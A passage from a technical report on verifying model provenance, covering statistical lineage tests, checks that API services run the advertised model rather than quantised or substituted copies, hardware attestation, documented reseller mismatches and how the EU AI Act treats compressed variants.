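Here n is the number of independent models, and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the suspect. With the seven independent models in the LLaMA-2 comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Llama-2-7B-chat reaches this minimum with a score of 0.995, but a model that scored 0.01 would reach it too, because the formula uses only rank. A p-value of 0.05 would require 19 independent models, and 0.01 would require 99.

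Independently trained reference models are hard to find, since the models must have the same number of layers and hidden dimension, and training one from scratch is expensive. Adding fine-tuned copies does not help, because 20 copies of one model provide little more information than the original. In their experiment with networks that do not process language, Thakur and Khoury had 84 unrelated pairs but only three reference models, and they warn against treating the pairs as 84 independent observations.

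The gap between 0.995 and 0.001 is still persuasive. An investigator could fit a distribution to the scores of unrelated models and calculate how improbable 0.995 would be, but the result would depend on that distribution remaining accurate far beyond the observed scores.

The test requires matching shapes, which seriously limits its use on compressed families. It cannot compare Ministral 3 8B with Ministral 3 14B, because the 8B model has fewer layers and a smaller hidden dimension. Adapting the test to different sizes would not be enough, because Mistral also rotated the hidden dimension before cutting it. Thakur and Khoury show that such a rotation destroys the similarity between centred products. They consider rotation an unlikely way to disguise a model's origin, since it would change the outputs of models like LLaMA and Mistral. But Mistral retrained each model after pruning, so it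 did not need to preserve the outputs.

The test applies to models of the same size, such as Ministral 3 8B Base and its instruct version, but it cannot show which came first because the score is the same in both directions. Sibling models, such as the instruct and reasoning versions, would probably also score highly, since they inherit their weights from the same base model.

### Traces of the training order

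An investigator who can only send requests to the suspect needs a different kind of evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the parent's training documents. Language models memorise recent documents slightly better than earlier ones, an effect they call palimpsestic memorisation, after the parchments on which older writing remains faintly visible beneath newer writing. If the suspect descends from the parent, it should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to documents from late in the parent's training.

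Developers normally shuffle their data before training, which makes the test's p-value exact. A model from another training run may have been trained on the same documents and may predict some much better than others, but a random shuffle is no more likely to put those documents last than any others. This holds even if both developers used identical data, the case where the output-similarity test failed.

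If the parent trained on only five documents, the investigator would measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, then rank them from least probable (1) to most probable (5).

| Position in the parent's training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of probability under the suspect | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rows agree:

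ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1))

D is the difference between a document's two ranks, and n is the number of documents. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five documents can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of those orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more. If the suspect is independent, all orders are equally likely, so the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067.

In real models the correlation ρ is only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. With n documents, random variation in ρ is about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 is no larger than this variation with 10,000 documents, but with a million it is ten times larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

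The test works better if the investigator also has an independent reference model. Some documents are easier than others for any model to predict, and subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes much of this variation. For Pythia-6.9B-deduped and 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on nearly the same text in a different order.

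Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test found no evidence of descent for two small Pythia descendants, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.64. Fine-tuning had badly damaged these two models' ability to predict ordinary text and may also have erased the traces of the training order. Six models that had not trained on either of the Pythia orders all had p-values of at least 0.1.

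The traces can survive a long period of further training. After its first pass through the data, one version of OLMo was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. A test using 256 million tokens of queries could still detect the order of the data in that first pass, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

Most of the other tests used between 6.4 million and 64 million tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a 64-million-token test would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model. However, the provider might notice or limit so many requests. Ideally, the API would reveal token probabilities. If it returns only text, the investigator can give the model the start of a training document and check whether the model continues with the document's next token. Three million such requests to OLMo-7B, with one reply each, gave a p-value of 0.00016.

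A greater obstacle is that the investigator must know the order in which the parent was trained on its data. Mistral could test a suspected copy of its own model, but an outside researcher could not, because Mistral has not published its data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### When only text is available

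Sometimes the investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only text it may have generated, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this situation.

One method splits the parent's training data into batches, in training order, and counts how many short sequences of words each batch shares with a text. If the text comes from the parent, later batches should share more. For Pythia-6.9B-deduped, this gave a median p-value of 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens of text and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for another 30% of its original run, the p-value with 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.044. No ordinary account produces that much text, but researchers studying a whole platform might collect enough.

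The other method needs far less text but more computation. The parent's developer goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the end of training several times, with the same documents in a new order each time. Text from the parent should be more probable under the parent than under these retrained copies. With a 3-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and only two retrained copies, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely between trials. These p-values are approximate.

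This method stops working after a little fine-tuning. In the experiment with children's stories, it could no longer detect descent once the suspect model had trained on new documents equal to about 1% of the parent's training data.

### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one language model descends from another by checking whether the suspected descendant shares unusual wrong answers with the parent. Scholars use the same idea to work out which manuscripts were copied from which, by comparing the variants they share.

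Stemma relies on decision regions. If a model has to answer every question with A, B, C or D, its answers divide all possible questions into four groups, and each group is a region. Two related models should divide the questions in much the same way. Nobody can ask every possible question, so Stemma selects 40 that are especially informative.

The investigator starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU and gives each to the parent four times, rotating the order of the options. A question is kept if it meets these conditions:

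- The parent chooses the same wrong option in at least three of the four rotations.
- On average, the parent gives this option at least as high a probability as any other.
- An unrelated model chooses the same wrong option in fewer than half of the rotations.

Stemma uses questions that the parent answers incorrectly, since correct answers, which any competent model might give, would be poor evidence of descent. From these, it selects the 40 on which the parent is confident and an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.

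The investigator then puts these questions to the suspect in all four rotations, which makes 160 requests. The score is the proportion of replies that match the parent's wrong answer. Before this, Stemma tries up to six wordings on 100 other examples to find a wording that the suspect answers in a usable form, so the total can be several hundred requests. Each reply is at most 16 tokens long. Choosing the questions requires the parent's token probabilities, but the suspect only needs to return text.

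Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven groups, each descended from a different pretrained model. They compared 98 pairs of models from the same group and 672 pairs from different groups. The AUC, which is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, was 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma recognised 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). In a separate test, changing the standing instructions, sampling settings and similar conditions did not reduce its accuracy.

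The four rival methods did far worse, recognising at most 19.4% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. Much of the difference was due to the format of the requests. The rivals recorded pretrained models' behaviour using plain text but queried many of the suspects in a chat format. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, the best rival recognised 81.6% of the related pairs and Stemma 89.8%. The test by Nikolic and colleagues then had a slightly higher AUC than Stemma, 0.988 to 0.965.

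The false-positive rate may be less certain than 672 pairs would suggest, because the models come from only seven groups. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using these pairs, so it might not give exactly 1% on others. Three of the groups are Qwen models, so the test did include models with similar designs and training methods. A copier who knew that the questions came from MMLU could also train the suspect model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to prevent this.

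### Fingerprints from chosen prompts

Other methods search for prompts that produce a characteristic response from the parent, then check whether the suspect responds the same way. The prompts can be ordinary questions or unusual, computer-optimised text. As with Stemma, the investigator needs good access to the parent but can test the suspect using only prompts and replies. A provider that recognised the prompts could filter them or change the replies, so investigators have a reason to keep the prompts secret.

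Such fingerprints can be fragile. *LLMPrint* tests whether a suspect model has inherited the parent's preferences between pairs of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with Stemma, LLMPrint had an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing, though its developers might have obtained better results with other settings.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. This must be done before release, so it cannot help with models already public. Kuditipudi and colleagues also object that it requires altering the model. Their own test uses only the ordinary training run and still works if everyone knows how it works.

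### Error rates for compressed models

Much of the evidence on lineage tests comes from fine-tuned models, and the results for compressed ones are patchy.

| Test | Access to the suspect | Needed from the parent | Quantised | Pruned | Student from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Weights | 0 of 6 missed | 0 of 9 missed | 3 of 3 scored as unrelated |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, replies or existing text | Training order | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
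| Zhang and colleagues | Short replies | Token probabilities | Included in the overall 12.2% missed | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures for Thakur and Khoury cover only language models, and their pruned models had individual weights set to zero, with no layers or dimensions removed.

Stemma's benchmark contained seven quantised models, four at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, and six models labelled as distilled. All six distilled models had started from the weights of their group's pretrained model and then trained on another model's answers. One was a Mistral model that had learned from a DeepSeek model, and the correct result was to link it to Mistral. These models show that Stemma can be used on a descendant with a new teacher, but they do not show whether it would recognise a student by its teacher alone. A student trained from random weights might well copy some of its teacher's unusual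 mistakes. Stemma could then link the two, even though the student's weights do not descend from the teacher's.

Models like Ministral 3 are therefore the hardest case. None of the three papers tested a model that had lost whole layers and dimensions and then trained on trillions more tokens. The OLMo result suggests that traces of the training order could survive that much training, but OLMo had kept all its weights, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found weaker traces in smaller models. Researchers could try Stemma with few resources, but Ministral 3 3B has lost a lot of factual knowledge, and nobody knows whether it has kept its parent's mistakes. These nine models would make a useful benchmark because their ancestry is public.

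### Similar internal geometry

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a negative result for a version of the idea that two models must be related if they organise knowledge in the same way internally. The test covered 14 small models from six families.

Vicidomini took 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or the continent a place belongs to. For each kind, Vicidomini compared each model's internal vectors for pairs of true and false sentences and found the direction in which they differed most. Vicidomini then measured how closely the angles between these 33 directions agreed from one model to another. After a correction for measurement noise, agreement averaged 0.798, where 1 would be perfect, and was positive for all 91 pairs of models.

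Before running the test, Vicidomini registered the hypothesis that this agreement came from shared lineage. Two of the families included distilled models. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and 3B by pruning a Llama 3.1 model and then distilling, and Google trained Gemma-2-2B on a larger model's predictions. If shared lineage explained the agreement, these models should have agreed with the others more closely than models trained without a teacher, but they did not.

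| Model | Origin | Average agreement with the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Trained from scratch | 0.817 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Trained from scratch | 0.804 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pruned and distilled | 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Distilled | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pruned and distilled | 0.761 |

The comparison between TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and similar sizes.

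The study could not directly test whether a variant's map is closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's, because its 14 models included neither the Llama 3.1 parent nor Gemma's teacher. Models from the same family did agree more, averaging 0.861 compared with 0.786 for models from different families, a gap of nearly four standard errors. Some of the same-family pairs share weights, but they also tend to share training data and design, and the study did not separate these causes. One independent researcher did the work, and all the models have fewer than 4 billion parameters.

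Even so, an agreement of almost 0.8 between models from different families would mislead an investigator who assumed that unrelated models have nothing in common. As with the two Pythia models, a suspect model's score means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

### From a test result to an accusation

Lineage tests can reveal labelling mistakes as well as deception. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the version of the Pythia text without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no evidence of a correlation between the model and the order of that text (p = 0.91), but very strong evidence of a correlation with the order of the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). They concluded that the model on Hugging Face is probably mislabelled. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, and some of their results may depend on which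 version it was trained on.

The training-order test can help when two companies each claim that the other copied its model. A copy carries traces of the original's training order, but the original cannot carry traces of training that the copier did later. A lineage score computed from weights cannot settle the dispute, because it is the same whichever model came first.

But the accuser would have to prove that the training order is genuine. A dishonest company could query a rival's model, sort its own documents by the resulting probabilities, and present that as its training order, which would then correlate almost perfectly with the probabilities. A developer can avoid this suspicion by publishing a hash of the training order when it releases a model. In a later dispute, anyone can check that the order it presents is the one it recorded before the suspect model existed.

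Thakur and Khoury say that investigators should combine a test score with other evidence, such as release records and documentation, before they accuse anyone, and Zhang and colleagues say the same. A developer wrongly accused because of similar outputs could respond with its training logs and early checkpoints, which would show the model developing from random weights. A developer that had kept neither would find it much harder to disprove the accusation.

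## Checking which variant a service is running

Checking which variant a service runs requires a test that gives different results for the parent and its 4-bit copy. A lineage test should give the same result for both, because compression does not change a model's descent, so a good lineage test can be useless for this purpose. Thakur and Khoury's lineage score, for instance, could hardly tell a quantised copy from its parent. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on verifying coding services, raises a similar objection to tests that look for the closest match in a library of known models. If a provider secretly serves a derivative of the advertised model, the closest match will be the advertised model.

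The null hypothesis is now that the service runs the advertised model version. Rejecting it shows a difference, which could be in the weights, the settings or the instructions that the provider adds to each request.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's answers vary at random, so a single answer proves little. The tester therefore runs a two-sample test, collecting many answers from the service and many from a reference copy of the advertised model. The tester then measures how far apart the two sets are and works out how often two sets from the same model would be at least that far apart.

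Suppose a tester asks each model 100 times to name a colour at random: red, blue or green.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Service | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Expected from each if they are the same | 42.5 | 30 | 27.5 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows above them. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences over all six observed counts:

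χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Red contributes 7.5²/42.5, or 1.32, for each model, green contributes 2.05 for each, and blue contributes nothing, for a total of 6.74. Two identical models would average about 2 and would reach 6.74 or more only 3.4% of the time (p = 0.034). This counts as a difference at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at the stricter 0.01.

Such simple questions work because language models are bad at choosing at random. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that each model favours different numbers and letters, so even one-token answers can help identify it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a complete test on this idea. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, calculate a chi-squared p-value for each question, and combine the five p-values with a rule that gives the smallest ones the most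 weight. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The 5,000 reference answers cost up to 96 cents more, but the tester can reuse them.

Longer answers need a different measure of distance, because two 50-token answers are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the paper that set out the problem in this form, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Their distance is

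average matches within the reference set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer at 11, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, measure the distance again, and repeat this a thousand times.

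### Detection rates for quantised copies

Gao and colleagues tested their method on copies they quantised themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt for each side of the comparison. The table shows how often the test flagged each copy and, in the last column, how often it flagged the original when compared with itself.

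| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Original (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test always detected the 8-bit copy of one Llama model but almost never detected the 8-bit copy of another. It barely detected 4-bit rounding in Gemma-2 9B. This fits the uneven effects of quantisation that Cheng and colleagues and Kaya found. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the tester has already tried the test on a quantised copy of the same model.

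These rates also apply only when the tester can see the answers as tokens. Commercial services usually return plain text, and comparing characters instead of tokens made quantisation harder to detect. Gao and colleagues could make up for this by collecting five times as many answers, and each audit would still cost less than $5.

Swapping in a different model is much easier to detect. Even when comparing characters, their test caught every swap between models from different families and about three-quarters of swaps between similar Llama models. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, reports catching all 155 economically relevant substitutions among 16 commercial services, with no false alarms in 16 honest controls. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, none of which was a quantised copy of another. Results like these do not show that a test can catch a provider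 who only lowers the precision.

Other obvious methods do worse at that task. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, when guessing would give 50%. Earlier work had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier on different models. Benchmarks were little better, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Asking the models about themselves did not help either, because they rarely gave reliable answers about their size or precision, though they usually named their family and developer correctly.

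The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen3 model with the 16-bit version. On a prompt that allowed very varied answers, 42% of the copy's answers gave it away. On a prompt with little variation only 6% did, about the same as the false-alarm rate of 5%. If a provider sends a share ε of requests to the copy, and a share q of the copy's answers are revealing, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer is roughly

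m = ln(1 / 0.05) / (ε × q)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.42, this gives 3.0 / 0.042, or about 72 requests. This is a minimum because honest answers sometimes look revealing too, so a tester would need more than one revealing answer before accusing anyone.

### Why an honest service can fail

Two services can run identical weights and still return different text, partly because computers round after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the other requests being processed at the same time. A tiny difference can change which token ranks highest, after which the two answers diverge. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. None of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

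Settings have larger effects. Providers choose how random the answers are, penalize repetition and add standing instructions, usually without documenting any of it. The template that wraps a user's message can also differ. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date, but Gao and colleagues compared token counts and found that the services were apparently using an older template without it. They switched their reference copy to the older template because otherwise their test might have measured the effect of the date.

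Miao and colleagues measured how often a service running the right model still passed their test with altered settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time when the system prompt made a harmless request, such as for lowercase answers or a particular output format. A service may therefore fail the test only because of an extra line of instructions, even though it runs the right model.

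One solution is to compare the service with many acceptable configurations instead of one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the advertised model themselves in 16 to 19 configurations, with different levels of randomness, penalties, system prompts and precision. For each answer from the service, they calculate how surprising it is under the advertised model:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

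The surprise is the sum of −ln(p) over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the advertised model gives each one. The test first adjusts the assumed level of randomness until the z values balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3. An answer written by another model often contains a few words that the advertised model would hardly ever choose, and no single level of randomness can account for them. If the count exceeds what almost any acceptable configuration would produce (between 5 and 8 out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request), the service fails the test.

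The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests and less than 16 cents in fees, it caught at least 69% of providers that sent only 10% of requests to another model in 13 of 16 settings. In part of the same experiment, Mei and colleagues adjusted *Model Equality Testing* to tolerate the same configurations, and it then caught none of the cheats. Their own test detected at most 7% of substitutions when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, and the answers were long. It also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt between 79% and 99% of the time.

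Services running 4-bit weights nearly always passed the test on short answers, partly because Mei and colleagues deliberately included 8-bit and 4-bit copies among the acceptable configurations. They wanted to catch providers that use a different model. A customer who objects to 4-bit copies would have to remove them from the list and recalibrate the test. Statistical methods can't be used to determine whether a 4-bit copy is an acceptable way to serve the advertised model, so the tester has to decide that beforehand, ideally by reading what the provider has promised.

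Testing many services also raises the risk of false accusations. If a tester checks 20 honest services at a threshold of 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) sets out a procedure to prevent this. The tester fixes the prompts, answer categories and number of requests in advance, keeps answers that fit no category, and applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when more services are tested. With 20 services, the lowest p-value would have to be below 0.0025 (0.05/20) to count as a failure.

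### Services that use several models

A router sends different requests to different models, for example to a cheaper one when demand is high. The service's answers are then a mixture, and the substitution is harder to detect when the substitute supplies a smaller share of them. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, *Model Equality Testing* flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag a service that used only the original models.

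A tester who has reference answers from both models can estimate the share of requests each one handles. Suppose the advertised model names red 50% of the time, the substitute 20%, and the service 41%. The substitute's share is then (50 − 41) / (50 − 20), or 30%. Miao and colleagues do this for all answers to all five questions at once, choosing the substitute and share that make the observed answers most likely. In simulations of an even split, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The method assumes that the router treats all requests alike.

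A dishonest provider does not have to do that. It can detect well-known benchmark questions, or the same colour question repeated 50 times, and send only those requests to the advertised model. Ordinary prompts, each used once, are harder to recognise. Mei and colleagues took theirs from real conversations, coding tasks and mathematics problems. But a test only covers the requests the tester sent, and a provider could also treat some customers differently.

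### The missing reference

All these tests need answers from a copy that the tester trusts. For an open-weight model such as Ministral 3, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and generate those answers. The trusted copy must use the published precision, which is 8 bits for the Ministral 3 instruct models. Comparing a host's answers with those of a 16-bit conversion would be a mistake if the conversion behaved differently from the 8-bit model.

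For a closed model, the best available reference is usually the developer's own API. Comparing against it is enough to check a reseller, but it cannot show whether the developer serves the version it tested. In the example at the start of this report, the developer evaluated the parent but served a compressed copy. An outsider who compared a reseller with the official API would find that they matched, because both would be serving the copy.

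An evaluator could close this gap with little extra work by collecting a few thousand answers to simple questions during safety testing and keeping them private. After release, anyone holding those answers could put the same questions to the public service and compare the results. The developer would have to let the evaluator query the exact version being tested and disclose the settings of both that version and the public one. The comparison could still miss a well-made quantised copy, but it should catch a switch to a substantially different model.

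### Published output probabilities

An API that returns token probabilities gives the tester much more information than one that returns only text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary between requests for the arithmetic reasons described above, so they compare averages over ten requests and reshuffle the data to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

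Chauvin and colleagues' test reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. *Model Equality Testing* became reliable only when half were removed. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for *Model Equality Testing*. The benchmark did not include quantised copies, but a test that detects such light pruning would probably detect most 4-bit rounding too. The test's sensitivity is also a drawback, because a new chip or a software update can trigger it.

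Providers can usually return probabilities by switching on a feature their software already has, but many choose not to. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them. Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies that offered probabilities in March 2025, and Anthropic and Mistral among those that did not. A dishonest provider could also send the advertised model's probabilities whenever it suspected a test.

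Where an API returns only text, a tester can look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) shows that such prompts become extremely sensitive when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is close to zero. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is

e^((z₁ − z₂) / T)

where z₁ and z₂ are the model's raw scores for the tokens and T is the temperature. With equal scores, each token appears half the time. If rounding the weights raises one score by only 0.02 and T is 0.01, the ratio becomes e², and that token now appears 88% of the time. The tester needs an API that allows such a low temperature and actually applies it.

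### Secure hardware and inspection

Statistical tests infer a model's identity from its behaviour. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, can provide more direct evidence through a process called attestation. As software loads into this area, the hardware calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot read. If the hash also covers the model's weights, a customer can compare it with a published one. Because compression changes the hash, attestation can distinguish variants that no test of outputs could tell apart.

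Some recent NVIDIA data-centre chips have this feature. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 chip to measure how much the feature slows the model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the number of tokens produced per second fell by 2.9%, and the delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, speed fell by 15%. The experiment did not cover much larger models, which run on many chips at once.

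For attestation to work, the provider needs the right hardware, must offer customers the signed measurements, and must use serving software that outsiders can examine, since a hash of unknown software doesn't show what the software does. The developer must publish the hash of the version it evaluated. Customers also need to know that their own requests reach the attested machine rather than another one, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

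A provider could in principle use cryptographic proofs to show that it had run the right calculation, which would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. These proofs are still far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

An auditor could instead inspect the provider's systems, hash the weight files on the serving machines, and compare the hashes with those recorded for the evaluated version. The auditor could also check system prompts, filters and routing rules. The developer would have to give the auditor access to confidential systems and keep logs of every deployment, because the auditor can't tell from a single visit what runs on other days. The auditor would also have to check that the inspected machines are the ones that handle the public's requests.

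### Known mismatches

The most serious evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it. At least 187 research papers had used them. The researchers tested eight models at each of three such services with LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to a few chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. One advertised as GPT-4o-mini matched the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

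Some mismatches are hard to explain as cost-cutting. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched a 9-billion-parameter model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official results on a mathematics competition, and a model that small could hardly do so well. The tool may have detected a real difference but named the wrong substitute. In a controlled check, it was wrong 4% of the time.

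A service could also pass the identity test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. They did not ask the resellers to explain, because a warning might have changed how the services behaved, and they do not claim to have proved intent.

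Established hosts have also served something other than the published model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions and failed it only if it differed from both. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, and for Llama-3 8B they were about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. The cause could be quantisation, different sampling settings or a software error, and the test cannot tell which. The companies had no chance to explain before publication. Only two of the nine disclosed any change that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, said it used quantisation, but its endpoints passed every test. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's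 three authors, co-founded Together AI; the paper states that the company was not involved.)

Faulty serving software can produce similar differences even when a host has the right weights. After users complained in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared several hosts of its open-weight model, Kimi K2, on function calling. Some hosts produced malformed calls far more often than Moonshot's own service did. Moonshot responded with technical advice for the hosts, which suggests that it saw faulty serving software as at least part of the problem.

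A developer can also choose to have one variant tested and release another. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the weights that Meta released for download were different. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement and said that it routinely experiments with custom variants. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

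Sometimes only the model's instructions change. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of X, the social network, received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Even a perfect check of the weights would have missed all three if the weights had stayed the same.

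## When a variant counts as a new model in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider must document the model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. For the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company that compresses one model into nine needs to know whether it must meet these obligations once or nine times.

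The Act doesn't settle whether a compressed variant is a new model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces those obligations, interprets the Act. Under the guidelines, a compressed variant counts as the same model if the original developer made it, but may count as a new one if someone else did.

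### One pre-training run, one model

Providers of models with systemic risk must manage the risks throughout a model's lifecycle, so the Commission had to define that lifecycle. It acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make a model hard to delimit, so it defines the lifecycle broadly. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main training run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything that the provider, or a contractor acting on its behalf, later develops from that run is still the same model, both before and after release.

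The Commission's rule covers "any subsequent development" by the provider, and distillation and quantisation are only examples. The rule therefore clearly covers a pruned copy, although the Commission doesn't mention pruning.

A variant with a long training run of its own is harder to classify. Although Mistral trained each Ministral 3 base model on 1 to 3 trillion tokens after pruning, the models started from weights that already had general capabilities, so the better reading is that this training continued the parent's development. A student that starts from random weights is even harder to classify, because it acquires all its capabilities in its own run. The Commission's mention of distillation suggests that the student belongs with its teacher, but its definition of a large pre-training run suggests that the student is a new model.

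A variant that counts as the same model is still subject to the rules. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. A provider that adds a compressed copy therefore has to update its existing documentation but doesn't have to create a second set.

### Whether the rule has changed

The Commission's preliminary version from April 2025 dealt with new models made by the original provider as well as by outsiders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions and concludes that the original provider's later work is "never a new model" under the July text.

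artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the July text was also a draft, which the Commission planned to adopt formally after translation. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, dates the adoption to November 2025. It describes the same lifecycle rule, under which distillation and quantisation by the same provider "generally" form part of one lifecycle. The Commission's download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the text in 24 languages and lists no later revision.

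The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has since published answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that one part covers models modified by another actor, and that duties can shift with the level of modification and who has operational control. As CADE describes them, the answers add detail on modifications by other actors but do not change the rule for a provider's own variants.

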